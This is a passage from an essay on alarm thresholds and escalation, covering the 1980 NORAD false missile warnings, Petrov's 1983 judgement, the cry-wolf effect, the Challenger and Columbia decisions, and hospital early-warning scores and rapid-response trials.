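The next fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation. Early on the morning of 3 June the fault returned and lasted much longer. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), run by the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig, pieced together a timeline of that morning, in Eastern time, from documents that disagree on some details.

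| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | With the screen clear again, crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
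| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The duty officer still escalated to a threat assessment conference at 2:49. Hart and Goldwater accepted that he did it to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project calls this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already judged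 the data false nine minutes earlier. It suggests instead that the operators were following checklists that didn't cover what to do when they distrusted the machine. Pacific Command launched its aircraft because the conference was in session, although nobody on the call believed there was an attack.

NORAD could not see the false warnings the others were receiving. The fault was in a device that turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages, so NORAD's own screens stayed clear, and it had no display of what it was sending out. To test the lines, the device constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. This explains the warnings of 200 and 2,020 missiles, but not the warning of 9,000 on 28 May. NORAD also could not get the suspect chip to fail again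 in later tests, which surprised Carter when Brown told him in July.

On 6 June the error recurred while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce it. New software meant to catch the error missed it. SAC's crews started their engines again, but the display conference ended four minutes after the first false reading. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) noted that the response did not escalate to a threat assessment conference. SAC did not end its own alert for 17 minutes.

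NORAD then removed the missile count from the line-check message, added error checks, and gave its staff a screen showing what they were transmitting. It also built a separate site for testing software. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, said these changes should prevent a repeat of either failure. The report also called for NORAD to be released from having to use standard military computers that did not meet its needs. A 1985 GAO report, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, blamed the false warnings on the chip and on lax test procedures, and noted that the system still used incompatible computers.

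SAC changed its threshold too. According to the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from July 1980, SAC would now wait either for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for data directly from the sensors. This rule would have kept the crews in their barracks on both days. It was better than requiring larger numbers on the same screen, because a real attack should show up on the sensors and a faulty chip should not. However, it would cause some delay if the sensors or the lines to them failed. Commanders still weigh delay against false alarms. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026) finds that American warning doctrine for regional commands accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert forces.

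### Petrov's decision, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command center for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how a computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which the system classed as a missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But they could also look at the satellite's picture, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov told the command center above his that the alarm was false.

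He had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He had trained for an all-out American attack, but the computer reported just five missiles. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him even in a tense year. The satellite system had entered service only the previous December, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches either, according to RFE/RL. In signal detection terms, the low number was itself evidence of a false alarm, because a malfunction was more likely than a real first strike to produce a report of five missiles. Investigators later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

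The alarm went automatically to the general staff, as Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) also mentions, and Petrov supplied the assessment that followed. Many versions of the story wrongly say that he disobeyed orders by keeping the warning from his superiors.

Experts disagree about how much depended on that assessment. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), thought there might have been a nuclear war if Petrov had followed protocol. Podvig thinks that very unlikely. Alarms reached the general staff fairly regularly, and he finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on this one. If they had believed it, their next step would have been a preliminary command, which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation,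 normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In January 1978, a radar commander showing his equipment to a party official had sent a simulated Chinese attack to the general staff. An army command center cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and no one began the procedure for retaliation. Podvig's case is persuasive, though he concedes that there are hardly any Soviet documents on such incidents and that he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

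### Whether false alarms wear down the response

Podvig argues that the Soviet warning system's poor record helped prevent disaster, because operators had learned to doubt it. Brown, by contrast, worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one, and in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) he promised Carter that he would prevent this. Psychologists call this tendency the cry-wolf effect, and the evidence for it is mixed.

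In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he warned them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. Studies of tornado warnings have looked beyond fear to casualties and behaviour. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher share of false warnings. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether residents reported taking shelter. Residents did not know the record and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Both results can be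 true, since one concerns casualties and the other reported behaviour, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

If the effect is real, it changes where the threshold should be. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) starts with the fable. Six villagers who respond each lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total, and a wolf would kill three sheep, worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, which is the cost of responding (C) divided by the loss (L). (This is equivalent to the earlier threshold rule, with a false alarm costing C and a miss costing L − C, because responding to a real wolf also costs C.) Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers stopped responding long before that.

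So Roulston and Smith let the share of people who comply, q, depend on the warning threshold. In their simplest version the two are equal: if forecasters warn only when the danger is at least 70% likely, 70% of people respond. Suppose also that every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common and that taking precautions costs almost nothing. The share of losses that warnings prevent is then

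p_w × (1 − p_w²)

where p_w is the threshold. The first factor is compliance, and the second is the share of expected losses that come after a warning. The product is greatest at p_w = 1/√3, or about 58%, when warnings prevent 38% of losses. With a 1% threshold they would prevent only 1%, because hardly anyone would listen. Without the cry-wolf effect the best threshold would be close to zero. Roulston and Smith point out that Britain's weather service used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather.

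That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. When dangers are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, moving the threshold saves less than 5%. Roulston and Smith also admit that the relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. They would prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let each user decide. NORAD's levels of confidence did something similar for the people on the conference call.

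SAC's crews were under orders, so they ran to their aircraft on 6 June as they had three days earlier, even though NORAD knew by then that its equipment was producing false warnings. If anyone responded less strongly the second time, it was the officers on the conference call, who ended it after 2 minutes, compared with 18 for the first. The shorter call could reflect the cry-wolf effect or ordinary learning. Learning seems more likely, because NORAD again checked the sensors before it answered.

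### A safe system or a lucky one

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alerts had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. People had caught the machines' errors before anyone did anything irreversible. Brown had drawn much the same conclusion in November 1979. A commentary in Warrior Maven argues that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated, because no missile attack conference ever took place.

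The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alerts might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, and that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoided the question of how they had designed the system. Sagan drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody can foresee. He contrasted it with research on organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, a leader of that research, objected that his group had never claimed such organisations could rule out accidents.

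A rough calculation illustrates Sagan's first point. In the first half of 1980 there were 69 display conferences about possible threats. If those events came at random, the chance of one falling within the 33 minutes of the 3 June alert was a little under 1%. The strongest reason to dismiss the warning that day was that the sensors had detected nothing, and a launch like the one in March would have weakened that reason. The chance is small for a single alert, but the chance of at least one such overlap grows with each further alert. In a crisis, when both sides are moving forces, false displays and real launches would also no longer be independent. Low tension had also helped in 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

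Soviet officers might also misread the starting of American bombers' engines as preparation for an attack, a danger that no one on the American conference call could assess. After the November alert, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such errors carried tremendous danger. Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point and complained that officials in Washington were complacent about false alerts. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing for take-off might raise their own alert in turn. An official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

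The conference counts don't show how often the system would miss a real attack, because no attack came. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first.

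## The space shuttle Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built. Thiokol's engineers had worried about these joints for months, and the night before the launch they recommended waiting for warmer weather. The presidential inquiry led by William Rogers traced what happened to their warning in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, which relies heavily on testimony from the people who made the decision to launch.

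At NASA, each manager chose which problems to mention to the manager above, whereas false missile warnings had gone to every command post automatically. Thiokol certified its boosters to project managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama (Level III). These managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from Houston (Level II), and he reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters (Level I). Before each launch, Flight Readiness Reviews moved up through these levels.

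### How damage became acceptable

Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, sealed each "field joint" between a booster's segments. The designers expected no hot gas to reach either ring. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load when it should have closed, which could leave the secondary ring too loose to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, said it was unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed, but the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. In December 1982 Marshall formally stopped counting the secondary ring as a reliable backup, but managers there and at Thiokol kept citing it as a reason to fly.

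Damage to the rings, in the field joints and in a similar joint at the nozzle, began on the second shuttle flight.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Nobody reported it at the next top-level review |
| February 1984 | Erosion of one field-joint ring and one nozzle ring | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches; a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
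| January 1985 | Gas passed two primary field-joint rings, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring behind it eroded too | Managers blamed a weak leak test and raised its pressure |
| October 1985 | Gas passed two primary field-joint rings | Nobody reported it at the next top-level review |

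The 1984 limit left a margin of about 5%. The April 1985 damage was nearly twice the supposed maximum, but managers reasoned that the limit applied only to rings that had sealed, which this one had not. Commissioner Sally Ride, an astronaut, suggested that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, answered that the field joints were already getting the stronger leak test.

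Another commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe flight became a reason to accept the same risk again. A clean record was also weak evidence of safety. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

The warnings also lost detail as they moved up through management. After the January 1985 flight, the coldest until then, Thiokol noted in its analysis for the next readiness review that low temperature made gas more likely to get past an O-ring. Mulloy took an 18-page version to the review above his own. The version that reached Level I was a single chart that did not mention temperature. Aldrich discovered after the accident that Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his office had received no anomaly reports about it.

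### The launch constraint

In July 1985, after Thiokol took apart the nozzle joint from the April flight, Mulloy and a Marshall committee placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Marshall's rules required that the problem be resolved before each flight, or that someone give sufficient reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Rogers Commission he understood the constraint to mean that he had to present the latest damage at each readiness review and check that it was within past experience. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to Level II, but Aldrich and Moore never learned of this one.

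Thiokol's engineers were becoming more alarmed. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, warned the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a field-joint failure could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but by October Robert Ebeling, another manager, was complaining in a report that began "HELP!" that colleagues were delaying it by every possible means. Ebeling thought that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. He told other members of the task force, but later admitted that they were the wrong people to tell.

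In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although no fix existed. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said that Marshall had asked for it. Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the closure, that the entry was a clerical error, and that because of it nobody raised the launch constraint in Challenger's readiness reviews.

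In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials at NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission judged that the history they presented was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for launch time on the morning of 28 January was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F, in January 1985. Ebeling called the engineers together. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked that the engineers, not the company's managers, decide what to recommend.

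After a first call at 5:45 p.m., two officials at Marshall disagreed about what they had heard. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed study. He did not alert Aldrich, and he later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that this had been his decision.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that rubber hardens in the cold and so takes longer to seal a gap. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He had inspected the blackened joints himself, but his judgement counted for little without figures. Testers' misgivings about an OpenAI model would also count for little in 2025, when its metrics looked good. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster,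 who ran the company's booster program, supported it.

NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering official at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private.

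Thiokol's staff talked for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. When Kilminster read out their reasons to NASA, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke.

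Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night he felt he had to show that they weren't, and he said "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". This reversed the burden of proof, so that delaying the launch required near-certainty that the boosters would fail. Feynman pointed out that no such proof could have existed, since five of the six field joints did not fail.

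Not everyone who took part agreed that this had happened. McDonald testified that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, while Mulloy insisted that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) quote Russell as saying that the call felt much like an ordinary readiness review. But they cannot see how NASA's managers could have thought the shuttle ready without assuming that it would fly safely until someone proved otherwise.

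### The officials who never heard

McDonald kept arguing with Reinartz and Mulloy after the call. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight below the temperature for which the motor was qualified. Around 11:30 p.m., Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the matter was settled. Lucas, who was outside the chain of command for launches, did not tell Aldrich or Moore.

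Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. The launch director said he certainly would have, though hindsight may have made him more confident of that.

Mulloy argued that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so nobody needed a waiver, and that Level III had settled the question. One commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, replied that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Lucas had seen a signed recommendation to launch and believed that the two organisations were unanimous. As in Sah and Stiglitz's chain of reviewers, the level above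 received the approval without the argument behind it. A safety official might have offered another route, but the Rogers Commission noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite one to the call.

### The flights without damage

On the call, someone answered Boisjoly's argument about cold by pointing out that gas had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F. The managers looked only at flights with damage and saw no pattern. The seven flights with damaged field joints had flown at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and the coldest and warmest each had two damaged joints. But to find how likely damage was at a given temperature, the managers also needed to know how many flights at that temperature had returned undamaged.

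Simonoff (1999) gives the figures for all 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250.

The leak test was another possible cause of the damage. Before each flight, technicians forced air between the two rings, and at high pressure this blew holes in the protective putty, which let jets of hot gas through. In early 1984 NASA raised the pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. According to the flight records in the Rogers Commission's report, field joints were damaged on one of the eight inspected flights before the change and on six of the 15 after it. All four cold flights came after the change, so the test could have caused some of their damage. But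 temperature still mattered among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, since all four cold ones had damage and only two of the 11 warmer ones did.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the pre-accident flights to estimate what the engineers could have predicted. They fitted a logistic regression, a curve that relates a probability to another quantity and keeps it between 0 and 1. Applied to Simonoff's counts, this method gives

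log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

where p is the chance that any one of the six primary field-joint rings suffers damage and T is the temperature in °F. At 60°F the formula predicts damage to fewer than one ring per flight. At 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, it predicts damage to about five of the six.

Damage was not always fatal, so Dalal and his co-authors also estimated the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically, which was 13% or more at 31°F and 2% or more at 60°F. If the risks were 13% and 2%, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points. The wait would have been worthwhile unless it did more than about a ninth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. The 31°F estimate extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, so the true risk could have been quite different. NASA also disliked such calculations.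 IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying that "statistics don't count for anything".

### Whether a better chart would have stopped the launch

Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, blamed Thiokol's engineers for the missing comparison. In *Visual Explanations*, he argued that they had the right theory but that none of their 13 charts compared temperature with damage for every flight. He thought nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a simple scatterplot of the two.

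Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart, because they did not know the temperatures of all the earlier flights and never received the data they had asked for. The chart also mixes O-ring temperatures with air temperatures and combines every kind of damage into one score, although the engineers' main fear was blow-by, the escape of hot gas past a ring that has not sealed in time. The two flights that the managers compared differed greatly in blow-by. On the 53°F flight, the gas left jet-black grease over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees on two joints, while on the 75°F flight it left light grey traces over 30 to 40 degrees.

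The engineers also had test results, but these conflicted. When Thompson squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart, the rubber stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. But the seals had held in four ground firings of full motors at 47 to 50°F.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his reply answers the charge that he and his colleagues were confused about what they feared. It is a weaker defence of NASA and Thiokol. The temperature data existed, since the Rogers Commission compiled them within months, but neither organisation had analysed them in the year after the first cold flight. Tufte probably overestimates how much a chart could have helped. NASA's managers had already received an explicit recommendation not to launch, and no plot of flights at 53°F and above could have proved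 what would happen at 31°F.

### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the years of accepted damage as the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* summarises her study. In her account, engineers find a result that departs from the design, investigate it, explain it and decide it is tolerable within some limit. The result then becomes normal, and they compare the next departure with it instead of with the original design. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. Vaughan thought that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own procedures, and that each warning had looked weak, mixed or routine when it arrived.

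Other accounts put more weight on the schedule and on the choices of particular managers. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's habit of containing serious problems instead of reporting them. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, says the commission believed that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. After its own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the underlying problem was years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, rather than poor communication. It also said that the drive for 24 flights a year had made launches less safe.

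Vaughan's account fits the period from 1981 to 1985 better. Managers accepted the first erosion when the shuttle had flown only twice, long before anyone was trying for 24 flights a year. The engineers accepted the damage too. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying in normal conditions, and in 1984 Marshall pressed Thiokol for more tests. Vaughan's account is less convincing about the night before the launch, because by then Thiokol's engineers no longer considered the flight normal and had said so. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him, but Boisjoly felt that management was under heavy pressure to launch. Whatever their motives, Reinartz and Mulloy knew about the dispute when they telephoned Aldrich and chose not to mention it.

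### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people learn from near misses. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to judge the manager of a space project. In one version the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, in another to a failure, and in a third to a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly differently from the one whose mission failed.

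In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same facts but told only one of them about earlier near misses. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This resembles what happened at Marshall, where erosion became less alarming with each flight even though leaks were still officially classified as capable of destroying the shuttle. However, the volunteers were judging an imaginary project and risked nothing, and Mulloy had calculations and test results as well as a feeling of safety.

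Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how people respond to near misses involving hazards such as hurricanes. People took more risks afterwards if they thought of the near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions if they thought of it as one that had almost happened. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study of NASA's own records, which found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

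### Columbia, 2003

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA faced a similar decision with a shuttle already in orbit. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times to get military images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests and cancelled one that was already under way. On 1 February Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

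The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had wanted the engineers to show a mandatory need for the pictures. The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers, who had to show that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. Taking a photograph is far less disruptive than postponing a launch, so a much weaker warning should have been enough. The board thought that if NASA had understood the damage early in the flight, it might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew, though at considerable risk.

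## Hospital rules for calling help to a deteriorating patient

No launch rule covered the temperature of Challenger's joints, so Thiokol's engineers had to argue for a limit the night before the flight. Many hospitals try to spare their nurses such arguments by writing down in advance which measurements oblige a nurse to call for help and who must come. Researchers have also tested these rules in randomised trials, which nobody can do with missile warnings or shuttle launches.

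### Turning vital signs into points

Since 2019, NHS England has required acute hospitals to use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, for adult patients (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, 2022). A nurse measures six vital signs and gives each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. A patient receiving extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the highest possible total is 20.

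This example uses an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman who had bowel surgery two days ago, and the scoring bands from the Royal College of Physicians' chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Measurement | Her reading | Range that scores 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 111–219 | 1 |
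| Pulse | 104 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 36.1–38.0°C | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

None of these readings alone would worry a nurse much, but together they require an urgent response. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) lists the required response for each score.

| Score | Next check | Response |
|---|---|---|
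| 0 | Within 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Within 4 to 6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any single sign | Within an hour | A clinician, usually a ward doctor, reviews the patient urgently |
| 5–6 | Within an hour | A ward doctor or acute-team nurse reviews the patient urgently and decides whether to call the critical care team |
| 7 or more | Continuous monitoring | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment, and usually moves the patient to a unit with closer care |

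This is graded escalation with written thresholds. Small differences matter near a threshold. If the nurse had counted 20 breaths a minute instead of 22, the patient would have scored 4, and the next check might have been six hours away. If the patient had instead seemed newly confused at 22 breaths a minute, she would have scored 3 more points and needed the emergency team. Staff who are worried about a patient should escalate whatever the score, so the rule sets only a minimum response.

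The college knew that too low a threshold would overwhelm the people who respond. The first version of the score treated 3 points for a single sign as equal to a total of 5. An analysis of a large set of patient records then found that calling help for every patient with a single 3 would increase the workload by 40% but detect only 3% more bad outcomes, so in 2017 the college gave a single 3 less weight.

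### What each cut-off catches

Pankhurst and colleagues studied nine months of records from a large Birmingham hospital. They took each patient's first score of the day and checked whether the patient died or had an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 24 hours. One of these outcomes followed 580 of 258,678 scores, a base rate of 0.22%. Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity", which is different from d′. "Specificity" is the share of harmless cases that raise no alert.

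| Cut-off | Hit rate | Specificity | Predictive value | Daily alerts per 100 patients, first score only | Daily alerts per 100 patients, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 79.3% | 0.7% | 20.8 | 117.6 |
| 5 | 46% | 94.8% | 1.9% | 5.3 | 37.6 |
| 7 | 26% | 98.6% | 4.0% | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| 9 | 13% | 99.6% | 6.5% | 0.4 | 4.4 |

At the cut-off of 5, more than half of the patients who went on to die or need intensive care had scored too low to trigger an alert, and 51 of every 52 alerts were for patients who did neither. d′ is about 1.5 at cut-offs of 5, 7 and 9, so moving between them mostly reduces either missed patients or false alerts by increasing the other. Around these cut-offs, raising the hit rate by 10 percentage points doubles the number of alerts. If each alert takes an hour, answering every score of 5 or more would occupy 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 beds, while answering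 only scores of 7 or more would occupy 2.7.

Of the patients who scored exactly 5, 0.8% died or went to intensive care within a day, compared with 0.4% of those who scored exactly 4. Visiting the first group urgently but not the second makes sense if missing one of these deteriorating patients is roughly 125 to 250 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit. That seems reasonable when a miss can mean a death, but an urgent visit will save only some of these patients, and it takes a clinician away from others. Pankhurst and colleagues think the alerts would compete seriously with other ways of getting a patient seen, and they want the college's thresholds reconsidered. Their figures come from one hospital and exclude patients with a decision against resuscitation. Some apparent false alarms may have been patients whom staff treated in time.

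Senior ward nurses at some hospitals already filter the alerts. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes how they may hold back an alert, for instance when the patient has a treatment plan in place, or escalate a patient who scores below 5. Alerts therefore pass through one more reviewer, though one who has seen the patient.

The 2017 revision also added a separate oxygen scale for people whose lung disease makes a low reading normal for them. According to *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, at a cut-off of 5 it reduced the workload for patients with a confirmed diagnosis by about 11%, but also lowered the hit rate by about 10%. Discrimination did not improve, so for predicting deaths the new scale acted mainly as a stricter threshold. (The college had another purpose as well, which was to stop staff giving these patients dangerous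 amounts of oxygen.)

### The MERIT trial

A good threshold helps only if someone who can treat the patient comes. In the 1990s Australian hospitals began setting up medical emergency teams, now usually called rapid response teams, which ward staff could call before a patient's heart stopped. The MERIT study, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in The Lancet in 2005, randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. Staff were to call the team for extreme readings, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90 or a pulse above 140, or whenever they were seriously worried about a patient.

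*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes two months of baseline measurement, four months of staff education and six months with the teams operating. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths, excluding arrests and deaths among patients with a decision against resuscitation. These are the rates for the last six months.

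| Rate per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the new team | Hospitals with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Main outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.64 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.74 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

Hospitals with the new team made nearly three times as many emergency calls, but their patients' outcomes were not significantly better. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later had an unplanned admission to intensive care.

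*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* suggests several reasons for MERIT's result. Hospitals varied so much that 23 were too few to detect a moderate benefit. In the control hospitals, cardiac arrest teams also attended some patients whose hearts had not stopped, which made the two groups more alike. MERIT staff had only four months to prepare. The hospital in the surgical study prepared for 12 months, and its staff made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate. Long-term mortality after major surgery fell there, but this was one hospital with no randomised comparison. MERIT was therefore a fair test of announcing a new team and training staff for four months, but it provides only weak evidence of what a team can do when staff actually call it.

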